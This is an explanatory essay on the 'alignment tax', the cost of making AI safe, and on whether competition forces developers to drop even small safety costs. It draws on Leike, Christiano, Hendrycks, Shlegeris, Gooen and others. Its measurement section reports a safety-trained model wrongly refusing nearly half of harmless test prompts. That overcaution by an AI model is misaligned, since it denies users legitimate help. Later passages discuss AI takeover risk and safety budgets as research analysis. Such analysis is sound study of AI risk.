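# Does Any Alignment Tax Lose Under Competition? The Argument and Its Critics

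## What an alignment tax is and how it is measured

Alignment is the work of getting an artificial intelligence (AI) system to act as the people responsible for it intend. It is separate from capability, since a system may be very good at writing code and still mislead its user about whether the code works.

An alignment tax is the money, time or performance a developer gives up by aligning an AI system, compared with building an otherwise equivalent system without aligning it. The reference entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of the early writing on AI risk appeared, lists developers' time, extra computing and weaker performance along with financial cost. The tax matters because AI developers compete. If one company aligns its systems and its rival does not, the rival may have a cheaper, better or earlier product, which gives the first company a reason to stop aligning its own.

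### Where the idea came from

The idea of an alignment tax is older than the term. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, imagined two projects racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can handle most intellectual tasks. One project hurries where it can but takes enough care to have a better than 25% chance of success. The other cuts every corner. Yudkowsky proposed that, with the same ideas and similar computing resources, the careful project would need at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. The careful project would therefore take at least three years if the reckless one took two, and at least twelve if it took ten.

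The Alignment Forum's copy of the page, *aligning adds time*, sets out the reasons in full, and they come largely from other kinds of engineering. Most of the cost of a rocket goes on keeping it from exploding, and NASA has produced almost bug-free code at 100 times the usual cost per line. Yudkowsky also listed some delays specific to AI, such as building tools to monitor the system and waiting for a person to approve its major actions. These reasons make some delay very plausible, but the 50% figure is a judgement, and Yudkowsky offered it as one.

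Wiktionary traces the term *alignment tax* to a talk that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave in San Francisco in August 2019, and notes that he credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Christiano posted the talk that October as *AI alignment landscape*. It describes the tax as the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what its owner wants and one that is as competent as possible. The tax can be addressed by making developers willing to accept it or by doing research that reduces it.

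Soon after, Askell and colleagues (2021) measured the tax in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They defined "aligned" as helpful, honest and harmless, and tested how simple methods such as prompting affected language models' abilities. Small models lost some ability, but models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) lost little or even improved. Three months later, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that a low tax matters in practice because a high one encourages people to use more capable but unaligned models.

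### Three kinds of tax

Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, divided the tax into three types in a blog post, *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, dates the post to 2022. It must be from the last weeks of that year, because it mentions ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November.

A *performance tax* is a drop in how well a model performs. OpenAI made InstructGPT by training its language model GPT-3 on human feedback so that it would follow instructions. The first version did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of question answering and translation. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text back in recovered most of the loss, but not all.

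A *development tax* is the staff, data and computing that go into alignment. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT was 5 to 20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. Most of that bill does not grow with the model, so the same work on a model ten times as expensive would come to 0.5 to 2%. (Leike expected developers of larger models to spend more on alignment anyway, because more would be at stake.)

A *time-to-deployment tax* is the delay between having a trained model and having one fit to release. For GPT-3, OpenAI's delay was about nine months. By the time of the post, the team needed about three because it could reuse data and code. Leike warned against extrapolating from that trend, because at some point more capable models will need different alignment methods.

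Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, had already made nearly the same distinction, comparing AI systems with their rivals on performance, cost and completion date. Separating the three is useful because a developer can often trade one for another. More months of careful training, for example, may shrink the performance tax but increase the development cost and the delay. A single figure for the alignment tax usually covers only one of the three.

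### Turning lost performance into a percentage

A three-point drop on a test is hard to convert into money, so Leike expressed the performance tax as extra computing. If the aligned model needs T% more computing at run time (while it is answering users) to match the unaligned model on some task, the tax is T%.

One way to use the extra computing is to have the model write several answers and keep the best. If the aligned model always needs the best of two answers to match a single answer from the unaligned model, its computing doubles and the tax is 100%.

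Leike's second example contains a slip. Here the aligned model needs the best of four answers on a tenth of its tasks and a single answer on the rest. Leike multiplies four by 10% and gets a tax of 40%. But the unaligned model would also have written one answer for each of those tasks, so only three of the four are extra. With one answer as the unit, the average computing per task is:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3

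The aligned model uses 1.3 times as much computing as the unaligned one, and on Leike's own definition the tax is 30%.

How much a percentage tax matters also depends on the cost it applies to. Leike gives the example of AI systems that do alignment research for the next generation of models. If that research would cost 1% of the new model's development budget before tax, even a 1,000% tax raises it to only 11%. The measure works only where extra computing restores the lost performance. If a safety rule blocks a legitimate request, more attempts may not help the customer.

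### From a total tax to a negative one

LessWrong's entry describes two extremes. With no tax, the aligned system performs as well as the unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to release the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment removes all of the system's usefulness, so the choice is between an unaligned system and none at all. The entry places the likely tax between these extremes.

The tax can also be negative, when a safety method makes the product better or cheaper. InstructGPT is an example. Human raters preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters, trained to follow instructions, to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when GPT-3 was given worked examples to imitate. OpenAI would have wanted that training for commercial reasons alone. Leike points out that this comparison leaves out content restrictions, which may carry a tax of their own. Customers want a model that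 follows instructions and are less keen on one that refuses them, so whether the tax is positive or negative can depend on which part of alignment one counts.

Young expresses this range mathematically. A language model represents what it is processing as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space and each capability to another. For a single capability at an angle α to safety, the tax rate is τ = cos²α. The rate is 0 when the two directions are at right angles, so training can raise safety without affecting the capability, and 1 when they lie along the same line, so safety cannot change unless the capability does too. In between, the share of the achievable safety gain that is possible without reducing the capability is √(1 − τ), which is about 95% at a tax rate of 0.1 and about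 71% at 0.5.

Squaring removes the sign, so a rate of 1 results both when safety rises only as capability falls and when the two rise together, which is closer to a subsidy than a tax. Young handles negative taxes in a separate result. The theory also implies that part of the tax fades as models grow, while another part, which comes from the tasks themselves, stays. To test this, Young proposes plotting the tax on each task against model size to see which curves flatten out.

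### What safety training costs now

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough, current estimate of the loss in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. It defines the safety tax as the score on ordinary reasoning tasks before safety training minus the score afterwards, and counts any gain as a tax of zero. It tested seven kinds of safety training, including its own, on each of three open models derived from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. The scores below are averages, out of 100, over five tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

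| Model size (parameters) | Before safety training | After, worst method | After, best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.94 | 43.45 | 47.39 |
| 7 billion | 65.50 | 59.95 | 64.82 |
| 14 billion | 73.35 | 64.36 | 73.84 |

Of the 21 combinations of model and method, 18 lost points, and the median result was a loss of 1.7 points. The team's own method did best on every model, but its gains are small enough to need some caution. One of the five tests is a mathematics competition with 30 problems, where one more correct answer raises the average by 0.67 points, which is more than the gain on the largest model.

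The method adjusts individual training steps, each of which slightly changes the model's parameters. Sun and colleagues calculate which direction of change would improve safety and which would improve reasoning. Where the two conflict, they subtract the part of the safety step that opposes reasoning. This removes the loss in reasoning to a first approximation, though smaller losses can still accumulate. When the team applied the method to the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 86.63 to 85.29, while a score for the safety of its written reasoning rose from 37.98 to 72.99. The safety gain is worth the lower test score, but the drop is still an alignment tax. The training also used 1,024 specialised chips, which counts towards the development tax.

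These averages don't measure wrongful refusals, which users would notice sooner. Sun and colleagues also gave the 7-billion-parameter model harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Safety training raised the share it wrongly refused from 4.67% to 47.67%, and further training on harmless examples lowered it to 22.33%. Test designers write such prompts to provoke mistakes, so the rate in ordinary use should be far lower. The model that refused nearly half of these prompts appears, from its matching safety scores, to be the same one that lost only 0.68 points in the table.

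The size of the tax depends a lot on how developers do the training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes much of the damage to safety examples that come from another model and do not match how the trained model reasons. Rewriting the examples to match improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% with one safety dataset and 21.2% with another, compared with training on the original examples. Gains that large imply that the original examples had seriously harmed reasoning.

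The same alignment treatment can also reduce one model's performance far more than another's. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) reports that increasing the strength of alignment made two models of similar size more truthful but lowered their scores on a test of school mathematics. One model's score fell from 57.01 to 54.74, and the other's from 82.22 to 65.50.

Model size doesn't reliably predict the tax either. *The case for a negative alignment tax* quotes a finding, consistent with that of Askell and colleagues, that the tax falls on models below about 10 billion parameters. But in Sun and colleagues' results, two of the seven methods reduced performance more with each increase in model size, and one of them lowered the score of the largest of the three models by nine points.

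Researchers disagree about whether some loss is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a loss of general performance that safety training "will inevitably sacrifice", and finds that a slight loss remains even after attempts to reduce it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a later survey, concludes that the evidence supports measuring safety and usefulness together, without assuming a loss in advance. Its view fits the 2026 numbers better, but because 18 of 21 attempts produced a loss, it is sensible to expect a small one. For these open models, which are well behind the strongest systems of late 2026, the expected loss is roughly one or two points out of 100 with a good method and several times as much with a poor one.

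None of these scores converts directly into Leike's percentage of extra computing, so we can't use them to tell whether the tax is above the 10% that Leike thought might already be prohibitive in a competitive market. How much the exact size matters depends on whether the strict claim or the threshold claim is true. The strict claim is that under competition, developers will abandon a safety method if it has any alignment tax above zero. The threshold claim is that they will abandon it only if the tax exceeds some level, which depends on the market.

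## The case that any cost at all loses

Few researchers defend the strict claim that any alignment cost loses under competition. Those who worry about competition mostly argue that it makes safety harder to sustain, or that it rules out large costs. The most explicit statement that it rules out every cost comes from outside the research community, in a series of essays published in 2025 under the name "A. Nobody".

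### Who holds which version

*Capitalism as the Catalyst for AGI-Induced Human Extinction*, by A. Nobody, argues that safety is inherently unprofitable because safeguards reduce performance. A company that skips them has a more competitive product, so the most reckless companies outperform the most responsible ones. Governments face the same pressure, because the first country to build AGI would gain an overwhelming economic and military advantage. Regulation would not help, on this view, because companies would evade it and states would continue in secret. In *Driven to Extinction* (July 2025), the same author, writing as funnyfranco, announced a book based on the essays and mentioned having no academic background.

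The author, A. Nobody, made the strongest version of this claim in replies to readers on LessWrong, writing that alignment will be "optimised away" because a system that isn't optimising as hard as possible won't survive the race. Readers answered that the idea was old. One cited a 2011 text that had already described how everyone shares the risk of an AI disaster, while whoever builds AI first keeps most of the benefit. A. Nobody replied that earlier writers had called alignment under competition difficult, while the claim in the essays is that it is impossible. That is a real difference, and A. Nobody accepted being alone in holding the stronger view.

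The essays' reasoning doesn't quite support the claim that any cost loses, though. Their premise is that responsible development needs "massive safeguards", which supports only the claim that massive costs lose. The first chapter of *Driven to Extinction* treats alignment as all or nothing because almost any misalignment becomes fatal once a system can improve itself. If so, a developer can't get most of the safety for a fraction of the cost, which is a reason to expect a large tax. To show that a small tax also loses, the argument needs a market in which the smallest difference decides who wins.

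In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike treats a 10% tax as a threshold because being 10% more expensive than rivals could lose a company many customers in the long run. He thought this especially true of models sold through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the model, because those customers can easily switch suppliers. The claim assumes that rivals start with roughly equal models and that nobody enforces alignment standards on all of them.

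Leike's example was DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with cautious safety measures that blocked some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions, and more people adopted them. Leike pointed out that this is only a correlation, since the products also differed in other ways. Leike also thought that a tax discourages even developers who have no competitors, because a weaker model is worth less to customers and each day of delay costs revenue.

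In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin identified for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI systems could meet all three. Developers build different systems and base new ones on their own earlier systems or on their rivals', and customers adopt some systems more than others.

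Hendrycks then compares an AI that must never break the law with one that must only avoid getting caught. The second AI has every option the first has, plus others that it may rarely use but that give it an advantage when it does. This comes close to the strict claim, because any constraint that ever stops a system from doing something profitable is a tax. Hendrycks's own conclusion is more cautious, since he argues only about what selection will probably favour and accepts that unprecedented global coordination could stop the process.

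*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) is similarly careful. It says that some competitors will choose selfish AIs if choosing unselfish ones has "a clear cost to competitiveness". This may not apply to a tiny cost, and it leaves room for other competitors to choose unselfish AIs. Hendrycks's popular article *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (2023) is blunter. It describes a scenario in which companies hand more and more decisions to AI, and says that those that resist "don't stand a chance". But refusing a technology that all one's rivals use is a much bigger handicap than paying 1% more for a safe version of it.

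The historical evidence in Hendrycks's longer paper also involves a large gain. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, a later program that taught itself by playing, was far stronger and could learn several games, but its reasoning was much harder to follow. The field gave up transparency, an important safety property, for an enormous improvement, and it might not have done so for an improvement of 1%.

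Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, makes the argument about competition in general. Alexander uses the name of the ancient god Moloch for the forces that lead people to outcomes none of them wants. In one example, rats on an island spend their spare time making art. Their numbers grow until there is barely enough food. One group then gives up art to spend more time foraging, and slightly fewer of its members die in each generation. Eventually no rats make art, although none set out to abolish it. Alexander sees the same pattern in a clothing manufacturer who would like to pay workers more but would lose out to cheaper rivals.

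The strict claim holds for rats on the edge of starvation, because any time they spend on art is too much. Alexander applies it only where competition is intense enough. Spare resources, physical limits, the need to satisfy customers or voters, and coordination usually restrain competition, but he expects technology to weaken at least the first three.

### The premises

Put together from its various defenders, the strongest version of the argument has six premises:

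1. Rivals are equally capable. If none of them paid for safety, they could all offer equally good systems at the same cost.
2. The safe method costs something, however little.
3. Buyers care only about price and performance, and they switch freely.
4. Developers maximise profit, or lose their place to others who do.
5. Nobody compels rivals to pay the tax.
6. The harm from leaving out the method is an externality. It falls on people other than the developer and its customers.

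The conclusion is that no developer with any customers will use the method.

Economists make similar assumptions when they describe perfect competition. *Perfect Competition*, an essay responding to Alexander, lists them: many buyers and sellers, identical products and production costs, free entry and exit, full information, and no barriers to trade. Under these conditions the price falls to the cost of making one more unit, leaving producers nothing to spend on any other value. The essay accepts that the loss of those values is then "mathematically true". But if even one assumption fails, the price no longer has to fall that far. The argument for the strict claim is also logically valid, so the dispute is over whether its premises describe the AI industry.

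The argument shows that a safe developer will lose its customers to a rival that doesn't pay the alignment tax if the two are equally capable, the tax is above zero and buyers switch freely. Equal capability is easy to overlook. A developer whose models cost 5% less to run than anyone else's can pay a 1% tax and still undercut them all. In that case, the argument shows only that a tax loses if it exceeds a threshold set by the size of the developer's lead.

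To show that some rival will refuse the tax, the argument also has to assume that developers seek profit and that nothing compels them to accept it. A 1% tax that every developer accepts puts none of them at a disadvantage. The prize doesn't have to be money. One LessWrong reader observed that researchers in a socialist state would still compete for prestige and government resources, and A. Nobody agreed that any system with rivals racing for advantage would produce the same incentives.

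The externality premise explains why buyers don't pay for safety, and why the outcome is bad as well as cheap. In Alexander's example, customers would notice if a coffee plantation grew bad coffee, but competition still pushes it to clear the habitat of a rare bird, or to use a pesticide that makes customers ill without their knowing why. (The pesticide isn't strictly an externality, since it harms the buyer, but the price still leaves out the harm.) If buyers of AI suffered the harm themselves and could see where it came from, they would count safety as part of performance, and the tax might be negative.

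The claim that *somebody* will abandon safety is much easier to defend than the claim that everybody will. A. Nobody relies on the weaker claim when readers suggest that countries could cooperate, replying that some agreements may work but complete cooperation won't happen, and one hostile AGI is enough. This argument requires only one reckless developer beyond the reach of the law, but it assumes that a single unaligned system could cause a catastrophe even in a world full of aligned ones. It also has less to do with the alignment tax, because a developer could be reckless without any rivals.

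Another reader objected that the essays show only that extinction could happen. A. Nobody replied that, given enough time, "could" becomes "will". A constant 1% chance each year does add up to about 63% over a century, but the reply depends on the chance staying roughly constant. It would fall if safety methods became cheaper or governments got better at enforcing them.

### Losing customers

A developer that pays the tax can lose in three ways: its customers can leave, it can shrink over the years as cheaper rivals grow, or a rival can reach some decisive goal first. Losing customers is the simplest case and the one where the size of the tax matters least.

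Suppose two developers sell identical products. Without safety work, each unit costs 1.00 to supply. One developer pays an alignment tax of 1%, so its unit cost is 1.01. If both charge 1.05, either can win the whole market by charging 1.04, so the price keeps falling. At 1.01 the developer paying the tax makes no profit, and below that it loses money on each sale. The other developer can therefore charge 1.009, take every sale and keep 0.009 per unit.

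If the tax were smaller, the safe developer would still lose every sale, though its rival would earn less. At 0.1%, the safe developer's unit cost would be 1.001, and the rival would take the whole market by charging slightly less than that.

The two developers could seemingly avoid this by both paying the alignment tax. The table shows their profits in a market of one million units.

| | B pays the tax | B drops the tax |
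|---|---|---|
| A pays the tax | A: 0, B: 0 | A: 0, B: 9,000 |
| A drops the tax | A: 9,000, B: 0 | A: 0, B: 0 |

When both firms pay the tax, competition brings the price down to 1.01 and neither makes a profit. Either one can then gain 9,000 by dropping the tax while the other still pays, so the outcome where both pay is unstable. Once one has dropped it, the other earns nothing whether or not it pays. It might keep paying on principle, but it would have no customers, and every unit sold would still be unsafe.

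If both developers drop the tax, the price falls to 1.00 and they again make no profit. Buyers save 10,000 in total. If the unsafe product does 0.05 of harm per unit to outsiders, those people lose 50,000, which is five times what the buyers save.

Real markets can be even harsher. *Perfect Competition* describes "super-perfect competition", in which firms pay heavily to enter a market because they hope to dominate it later. Too many firms make the same bet, leaving is costly, and they end up selling at a loss, as in the essay's example of ride-hailing. A developer in that position has no profit to spend on safety. But the two-developer example also assumes identical products and no fixed costs, and AI companies have very large fixed costs.

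### Shrinking over the years

A cost can also matter when most customers stay. A company with higher costs has less to reinvest and looks worse to investors, so its rivals grow faster and new companies copy those rivals. Nobody has to decide against safety for this to happen. The argument therefore needs only some developers to maximise profit, and enough time for them to replace the rest.

Hendrycks and colleagues give two examples from the AI industry. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2019 adopted a capped-profit structure to raise enough money to keep up with richer rivals. Some of its safety-focused staff later left to found Anthropic, which came to believe that it too had to sell products. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the values of people at these companies "do not stand a chance against evolutionary pressures". The examples show that an AI company needs a lot of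 money and will change its structure to get it, but not that either company gave up a particular safety method because it cost slightly more.

Selection can also act on the AI systems themselves. If customers find that an agent with fewer restrictions gets more done, they will use it more, and developers will build the next version from it. Hendrycks expects this to happen much faster than biological evolution, because people or AIs can copy and modify software at will. A small disadvantage still needs many rounds of copying to have much effect, which gives regulators or developers time to intervene.

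### Losing the race to be first

In a race, the time-to-deployment tax matters most. If the first developer to reach some goal takes the entire prize and the rivals are exactly level, a one-day delay loses the race, just as a 1% higher price loses the market.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that companies with rigorous safety procedures will be slower and may lose to less scrupulous ones. Their evidence includes two industrial failures. Ford, under pressure from imported cars, planned to develop the Pinto in 25 months and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. Boeing hurried out an updated aircraft to compete with Airbus, and two crashes killed 346 people. Both companies sacrificed safety to save time, though competition in their markets was far from perfect. But neither case shows that a more careful company would have lost. Outsiders did not bear all the harm either,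 since Ford's own customers died and a jury found the company liable.

Between countries the stakes can be high enough to justify enormous risks. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine military leaders who believe that building a dangerous AI weapon carries a 10% chance of human extinction, while holding back means a 99% chance of losing a war. Suppose the leaders value avoiding defeat at 1, extinction at 0 and defeat at some number *d* in between, and suppose that the weapon would remove the risk of defeat. Then:

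Building: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

Holding back: 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × *d*

Building is the better choice unless *d* is at least about 0.9, so the leaders would hold back only if they thought losing the war was nearly as good as not losing it.

A critic on LessWrong challenged A. Nobody on this kind of reasoning. The critic wrote that if unaligned AI kills everyone, the developers are in a "suicide race" that they mistake for an arms race. Unlike an arms race, a suicide race can't be rational, so it should end once the people in it understand what they are doing. The critic added that chief executives don't poison their own employees to raise the share price, and asked why they would knowingly do the equivalent with AI.

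In the calculation above, the critic thinks the leaders have the wrong figure for the risk of extinction. If they value defeat at 0.5, holding back is worth 0.505, so building is the worse choice once that risk exceeds 49.5%. If building makes extinction certain, it is worth nothing, and even a likely defeat is better.

A. Nobody answered that extinction could happen without anyone knowingly choosing it. Poisoning employees would hurt a company at once, while cutting corners on alignment helps it in the short term, even if it eventually leads to catastrophe. A. Nobody agreed that the developers don't believe they are in a suicide race, but took this as support for the argument. Calling the race something else would not change the incentives.

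The critic is right that beliefs can change the incentives. In the price example, each developer gains by dropping the tax while the other keeps it, because the harm falls on someone else. A developer that expects to die along with everyone else expects no such gain. If its rival holds back, it does better to hold back too. Two developers who believed this, and trusted each other to believe it, could stop without anyone forcing them to.

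A. Nobody's reply is stronger when the danger is uncertain and each decision adds only a little to it. A developer that removes one safeguard might raise the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. It shares that risk with eight billion people but keeps the extra revenue, so it can profit from removing the safeguard even if it fully understands the danger.

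## The case that small costs get paid

Christiano describes two ways of dealing with an alignment tax, making developers willing to pay it and doing research that reduces it. Both assume that developers will pay some taxes and refuse others. According to the LessWrong entry, researchers can reduce the tax by putting more effort into kinds of AI that are easier to align or by making the existing kinds easier to align.

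If the strict claim were true, cutting the tax from 50% to 5% would change nothing, and most work on reducing it would be wasted. Researchers could be wasting their time, so their efforts to lower the tax are no evidence that developers would accept a low one. Christiano has separate reasons for thinking developers would.

### How large a gap society can handle

In *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, Christiano compares the cost of a safe system with the cost of the most efficient system that can do the same task. He thinks society has a good chance of handling a 10% gap but is pretty unlikely to handle a tenfold one. He would therefore rather see researchers raise safe systems from 10% of the best possible efficiency to 90% than from 1% to 10%, and he doesn't think they need to reach 100%.

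He argues partly that weak pressures can offset a small gap. He expects researchers and engineers to prefer projects they see as good for people, which would make safe systems slightly better and unsafe ones slightly harder to build. Regulation would also need to hinder unsafe projects only a little. A safety-conscious project with a long enough lead could tolerate even a large gap until it found a more efficient approach.

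A large gap also does far more damage over time, because resources compound. Christiano estimates that if unsafe investments were ten times as productive as the rest, their relative influence would grow by a factor of 30 to 1,000 each decade. He doesn't show the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. If ordinary resources grow at a rate *g* per year and unsafe ones at 10*g*, then after *t* years the unsafe ones have grown, relative to the rest, by a factor of:

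e^(10gt) / e^(gt) = e^(9gt)

His range corresponds to values of *g* from about 3.8% a year, near the growth rate of the world economy, to about 7.7%, nearer the return on investments. If unsafe systems are only 10% more productive, the exponent falls from 9*gt* to 0.1*gt*. Their relative influence then grows only 4 to 8% per decade and takes roughly 90 to 180 years to double.

Someone worried about competition can reply that a 10% advantage still compounds, and that these figures assume today's growth rates. If AI made the whole economy grow ten times as fast, the doubling would take only 9 to 18 years. That is still enough time to pass a law or improve a safety method, but it leaves much less room for delay.

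Christiano takes competition more seriously than his 10% figure might suggest. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, he called competitive pressure "in some sense" the only reason there is a problem. He then guessed that without it some of the problem would remain, perhaps a third, because people would still want to get richer sooner. In *Desiderata for AI alignment*, he writes that nobody can unilaterally adopt an uncompetitive method. He thinks society will make some sacrifice for alignment, but the larger the sacrifice, the harder it is to coordinate.

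For that reason he wants researchers to aim for a tax that shrinks towards zero as AI systems become more powerful. If, for example, the cost of alignment rose with the square root of a system's total cost, a system that costs 100 units might need 10 for alignment, or 10%. One that costs 10,000 would then need 100, or 1%. Christiano also favors the strict target for a practical reason. Researchers can fairly easily see whether a method could be competitive, but they will find it very hard to predict how uncompetitive it will be if it isn't, so people who settle for "a small tax" can easily be too optimistic.

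Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, regards an alignment tax of 0% as a "pipe dream", partly because a system that keeps people involved in its decisions will be slower and more expensive than one that doesn't. When a colleague dismissed some alignment methods as uncompetitive, Byrnes asked whether even a 1% tax would make a strategy insufficient. He suspected the colleague's real worry was that the methods would stop working beyond some level of capability, where the tax would jump to 100%.

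Anyone who agrees with Byrnes that a 0% tax is impossible and also thinks 1% is too much has to conclude, as A. Nobody does, that alignment can't survive competition. A sudden jump to a 100% tax is a separate danger, because a developer could willingly accept a 1% tax on every model for years and then find that no safe version of the next one can be built at any reasonable cost.

### What a developer is willing to spend

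Even a developer with close rivals may be able to give up some usefulness for safety. Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how it might do so in *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026). In his model, the developer has a safety budget, which is the most usefulness it will give up for safety, and it chooses the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost.

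Suppose a developer will accept a 3% slowdown. Measure A causes a 1% slowdown and removes 30 points of risk, B causes 2% and removes 20, and C causes 10% and removes 40. The developer adopts A and B. If researchers then reduce C's slowdown to 2%, the developer replaces B with C and removes 70 points of risk instead of 50, with the same total slowdown. Research that reduces the alignment tax can therefore help without eliminating it. The strict claim amounts to saying that competition leaves developers unwilling to accept any slowdown.

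Shlegeris gives two reasons why it might not. One concerns what he calls a *rushed reasonable developer*, which worries about the same risks as people urging caution but feels unable to stop. It may believe that letting a competitor who is a year behind catch up would be disastrous. For such a developer, he suggests defining safety as the chance that its own AI causes no catastrophe, and usefulness as the chance that nobody else causes one.

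That definition gives an explicit threshold. If both chances are 90% and independent, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Suppose a safety measure would raise the first chance to 94% but slow the developer down, which lowers the second. The measure is worth adopting as long as the second chance stays above 0.81 / 0.94, or about 86%. The developer should accept a delay that increases the danger from others by up to about 3.8 percentage points, and refuse a longer one.

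A longer lead can also increase the budget, because a developer already making fast progress may lose less by giving up some of it. Shlegeris cautions that this effect is weaker in practice because advances spread between companies through products, hiring, conversation and hacking.

The other reason applies to a developer that cares much less about the risk. Shlegeris calls this case *limited political will*. The people who want more safety have some leverage over the company, most simply because they work there and could quit. The company will accept safety measures up to some total cost, and the employees choose which ones to ask for. Even a company that cares only about profit can agree to this, if losing the employees would cost it more than the measures do. A rival that skips the measures avoids their cost but may find it harder to hire.

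Shlegeris thinks the model fails when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs or priorities, such as regulators, outside assessors or poorly informed staff. The developer then looks for the cheapest way to satisfy them, which may do little for safety. It has no general budget that someone could redirect to better measures. A demand that is easy to explain and verify, or that some group likes, may succeed where a cheaper and more effective one fails. Shlegeris thinks such cases may be more important than the ones the model fits. If so, the threshold claim is also too simple, because whether a developer accepts a tax depends on more than its size.

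People who fear competition can fairly reply that a safety budget above zero may still be far too small. Shlegeris himself expects AI companies to run something like a 10 or 20% risk of an AI takeover each year. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* plans for a company that leads by 1 to 12 months and accepts a large chance of takeover to improve its odds of winning, and it warns that the resources left for safety would not ensure a high degree of safety. Krueger (2023), in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, also expects companies to invest too little in safety, because preventing human extinction is a common good.

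In an earlier post, *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Shlegeris considers how small the budget could get. He imagines ten employees who worry about misaligned AI at a company that barely does. He gives them 3% of its computing and assumes that colleagues will undo anything that makes their own work harder. Rohin Shah, a reader, put the share nearer 0.3% and objected that almost every useful measure affects other people's work. The second objection seems more serious, because Shah thought 0.3% was enough to do something useful. It also means that a safety measure can use very little computing and still inconvenience colleagues a lot, which a tax measured as a percentage of computing would miss.

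### Paying only where the danger is

A developer could also keep the total tax low by using expensive methods rarely. Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, points out that the usual objection to costly safety methods assumes that developers apply them to every action an AI takes. If they spend 100 times the normal amount on 0.1% of actions and the normal amount on the rest, the average cost per action is:

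0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 100 = 1.099

The overall tax is 9.9%. In general, if a share *p* of actions costs *k* times the normal amount, the tax is *p*(*k* − 1). The table gives some examples.

| Cost of each protected action | 0.01% of actions protected | 0.1% protected | 1% protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times normal | 0.09% | 0.9% | 9% |
| 100 times normal | 0.99% | 9.9% | 99% |

The result depends heavily on the share of tasks that use the expensive systems. Gooen suggests fewer than 1%, but at 1% and 100 times the cost, the total bill almost doubles. The calculation also assumes that risky actions normally cost the same as others. If they normally use ten times as much computing, protecting 0.1% of actions also almost doubles the bill. Even Gooen's figure, an increase of about 10% in the total bill, is as large as the tax Leike thought might be prohibitive in a competitive market. Concentrating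 the tax therefore makes very expensive methods affordable only if developers can afford a moderate tax overall.

The developer may not have to spread the cost over all its customers, though. Gooen expects that if a company offered much more reliable agents at 100 times the price, some customers would choose them for their most important work. Everyone else would pay nothing extra. But customers will pay much more readily to protect their own databases than to protect strangers, so charging a premium for reliability works best when the harm would fall on the customer.

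Much depends on whether developers can identify risky actions in advance. Some are obvious. Gooen mentions developing and releasing the most advanced AI models, and says that moving a large company's database is clearly more critical than moving a local one. A reader of *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* asked what "top" tasks meant, since companies already run automatic checks on prompts for dangerous uses. Gooen replied that such checks mainly block plainly hazardous requests, whereas the "top" tasks are legitimate ones where a mistake would do great damage, such as work on a live database, especially one belonging to a nuclear weapons programme.

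Even a low rate of false alarms can raise the tax sharply. Suppose a filter catches all of the 0.1% of actions that are risky, but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. The expensive method then runs on about 1.1% of all actions, and the tax rises from 9.9% to 109%. A filter that flags fewer actions would lower the tax but miss some of the risky ones. A misaligned AI might also do damage through tasks that look routine, for example by leaving a flaw in ordinary code that someone later uses in an important system.

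Gooen's other suggestion avoids some of this difficulty. Companies give a few trusted people access to the bank account and make everyone else ask, rather than trying to predict which employee will misuse it. Developers could likewise arrange work so that only a small, heavily checked part of a system can do anything drastic. Gooen concedes that this won't help if risk is spread too widely across tasks to be concentrated, but doesn't expect it to be.

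Leike makes a similar exception in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* for AI systems that do alignment research. He thinks developers should share the results of this research, so these systems don't have to win customers. If a fixed amount of research would find a method that works on all future systems, the main question is whether its cost after tax is less than the amount humanity could raise in time. If the research would cost 0.5% of that amount before tax, a tax of 100 times the original cost would bring the total to only about half of it. A delay would be more serious, because capabilities could advance during the research.

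### Safety work that pays for itself

The most hopeful reply is that some alignment methods, sometimes called *alignment windfalls*, have a negative tax. One definition of a windfall is any investment that a company expects both to help align much more powerful AI and to raise the company's profits within 3 to 12 months. Competition then spreads these methods, because developers that leave them out fall behind.

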